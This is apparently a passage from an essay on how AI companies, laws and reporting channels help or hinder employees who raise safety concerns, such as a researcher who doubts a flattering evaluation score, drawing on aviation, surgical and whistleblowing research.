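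The rule about having solid data before speaking up could be especially harmful on a safety team. A researcher who thinks a score looks too good might spend a week trying to prove that something is wrong, and by then the company may have launched the model. An anonymous channel would protect her career but wouldn't stop her from waiting for proof. To change that, her manager would have to ask for doubts that nobody can yet prove, and thank people for them even when they turn out to be wrong.

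### Training, checklists and channels

Airlines use crew resource management to train crews to communicate better and to teach junior officers to question a captain. Salas and colleagues (2001), in *Team Training in the Skies*, reviewed 58 accounts of this training and found that crews generally liked it, learned from it and behaved more as their trainers wanted. They couldn't tell whether the training made flying safer, partly because accidents are so rare.

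Hospitals have better data on harm. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist asks everyone in the operating theatre to give their name and role, and asks the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses to raise any concerns before the first cut. When Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced it in eight hospitals around the world, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients and complications from 11% to 7%. But Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant reduction in either after 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted checklists. The hospitals in the first study may have had more room to improve, or the staff in Ontario may have filled in the checklist without much discussion. The checklist also covers precautions such as antibiotics, so neither result isolates the effect of speaking up.

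Reporting channels are harder to test because companies choose whether to have them. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, cite research finding that whistleblowers uncovered 40% of fraud in other industries, while internal audits uncovered 16.5%. AIWI's *AI Companies* describes a study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports faced fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The reports may have helped these companies fix problems early, or well-run companies may just get more reports and fewer fines, so we can't tell from the study what would happen if a badly run company set up a hotline.

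A company can also assign someone to find fault with a plan. Nemeth's experiments with devil's advocates suggest that colleagues may think less hard about an objection if they know the person raising it was assigned to object. A reviewer who decides for herself whether a test is sound avoids this problem, as long as her manager doesn't mind when she approves it.

### What AI companies promise

When AIWI began urging AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies in July 2025, only OpenAI had done so. The campaign also targeted Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one company responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

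Anthropic has since published a policy for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks from its models. AIWI notes that other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not made public. Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind had still published no reporting policy by late January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). Google might disagree, since it said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that its public code of conduct counts as a policy. In the same survey, xAI said its private policy covered only violations of the law, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said theirs also covered safety concerns that might not involve breaking any rule.

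OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is the most detailed of the public ones. Under it, the researcher with the faulty test could report an "AI Safety Concern" through an anonymous line. The compliance team would consult experts, check whether the right people had made the decision with enough information, and if necessary take the matter to a board committee. OpenAI doesn't treat this as a formal investigation. It aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but it sets no such deadlines for safety concerns, so the answer could easily come too late if the launch is a week away.

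Anonymity may also protect people less than it seems to. OpenAI promises that it can't trace the technical data behind an anonymous report, but if only two people have seen a test result, their manager can guess which of them reported it.

The policy forbids subtle retaliation, such as isolating someone, but it does not count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation. This exception is reasonable, since without it managers could not give a bad review to anyone who had raised a concern. But it can also be abused, because an employee would find it hard to prove that a poor rating was a punishment.

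AIWI judged that the 2026 policy addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations at least in part. But it found no appeals process and no clear sign that employees could enforce OpenAI's promises in court beyond their existing legal rights. The disputed dismissals of October 2026 have since given staff another reason to question how much they can rely on those promises.

### Do staff trust the channels?

AIWI interviewed current and former staff of leading AI companies and found that many did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. One person expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation", which is what Fischer's whistleblowers most often described. Another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. According to a former insider, managers automatically learned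 who had attended whistleblowing training, which would discourage the people who most needed it from attending.

These remarks show what some employees fear, but not how common those fears are. AIWI doesn't give the number of interviews, and people who talk to an organisation that supports whistleblowers may be more worried than their colleagues. AIWI and Coventry University have designed a larger survey that could help, with questions for staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI about what stops people speaking up and how companies evaluate their concerns. AIWI has promised a report, but no results seem to be public yet. The announced topics don't include personality, so the survey probably won't show whether hesitant people trust the channels less.

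AIWI warns that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. It cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal law. But nearly all whistleblowers start by reporting internally, as the Australian survey found, so this figure doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier. AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer first still makes sense, since a company's own lawyers must act in the company's interest.

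### Legal protection

US whistleblower law mostly protects people who report a violation of the law, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers don't involve one. The table compares three attempts to address this gap.

| Law | Whom it protects | Which reports about AI it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic risks; breaches of the law itself | In force since January 2026 |
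| EU AI Act and Whistleblowing Directive | Staff, contractors, job applicants and others | Breaches of the Act | Protection for AI Act reports due from August 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Substantial and specific dangers; breaches of federal law | Proposed |

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If the faulty test measures whether a model helps people make biological weapons, the researcher's concern has a good chance of meeting this threshold. If it measures bad medical advice, which harms people one at a time, her concern may not. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments also narrowed who the law protects. An engineer who notices the fault while working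 on something else might therefore have less protection than a safety researcher. The law does require large developers to give the employees it protects an anonymous reporting channel and monthly updates on their reports.

The EU's rules cover more people and allow them to go public in limited circumstances, for example if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. In late 2025, the EU opened a secure reporting tool for people who work with AI companies. Ganz and Koch note that the Whistleblowing Directive requires an acknowledgement within seven days and substantive feedback within three months. They think deadlines matter because people mostly stay silent when they believe nobody will act. But three months is a long time in an industry that releases new models so often.

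The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would be the first federal law specifically protecting AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Congress had not adopted them by 20 August, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

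The bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, a lower threshold than California's. An employee who won a retaliation case could get her job back and double the pay she had lost. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object to wording that protects a report only if the company also failed to respond appropriately to the danger. If the researcher's manager spent ten minutes looking at the test and declared it sound, the company could argue that it had responded, so she was not protected.

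They also point out that the bill would leave out many staff of independent evaluators, who test a company's models without working for it. Koch founded AIWI, and he and his co-authors campaign for stronger protection, so naturally they want more. Still, the gap is awkward because AI companies increasingly cite outside evaluators as a safeguard.

Ganz and Koch warn that if a safety researcher reports a fault, her employer might argue that she was only doing her job and that her report therefore doesn't count as whistleblowing. In some states, people hired to find dangers could then have weaker protection than colleagues who come across them by accident.

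A researcher who speaks up may have a lot to lose. The median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported data, with roughly half of it in shares, and it is unclear under existing law whether a whistleblower can recover lost shares. Foreign employees could lose their visas along with their jobs. These risks have little to do with temperament, and a law can reduce them for everyone.

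The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies lobbied against bills containing whistleblower protections because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic did openly support California's SB 53. According to Transformer, that bill defines employees more narrowly and sets higher thresholds than an earlier one that the state's governor vetoed.

### Do safer channels help hesitant people most?

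Hesitant people probably have more to gain from safer conditions, because outspoken people tend to feel safe already. Frazier and colleagues found a correlation of 0.30 between proactive personality and psychological safety, and suggest that proactive people feel safe even where others would see danger. Tedone and Bruk-Lee found that job satisfaction was linked to speaking up only among people who were not very outgoing. Neither study changed the conditions to see who responded.

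A new channel could also favor confident employees. To use it, an employee has to find out about it, trust it and decide that her concern is worth reporting, and a confident person may do all three more readily. The insider who felt uncomfortable asking about the procedure would get little from even an excellent one. A company could help by explaining the channel to everyone, so that nobody has to show an interest to learn about it.

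Helping hesitant researchers speak up would make a team less dependent on one person. Suppose again that four researchers each have a 10% chance of speaking up and a fifth has a 60% chance, so that the manager hears of a problem 74% of the time. If a safer channel raised each hesitant researcher's chance to 20%, the manager would hear of it 84% of the time. The benefit would be larger for problems that the outspoken researcher hadn't seen, where the chance of a warning would rise from 34% to 59%. If the channel instead raised only her chance, from 60% to 70%, the overall figure would be 80%, and the chance of a warning when she was away would still be 34%.

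A company could test whether an anonymous reporting channel helps hesitant researchers speak up by measuring its researchers' personalities and then opening the channel in randomly chosen teams. Matching reports to individual personality scores would destroy the anonymity, but the company could check whether reports increased more in teams with many hesitant members. Few safety departments have enough teams for a reliable answer, so several companies would probably have to run the test together.
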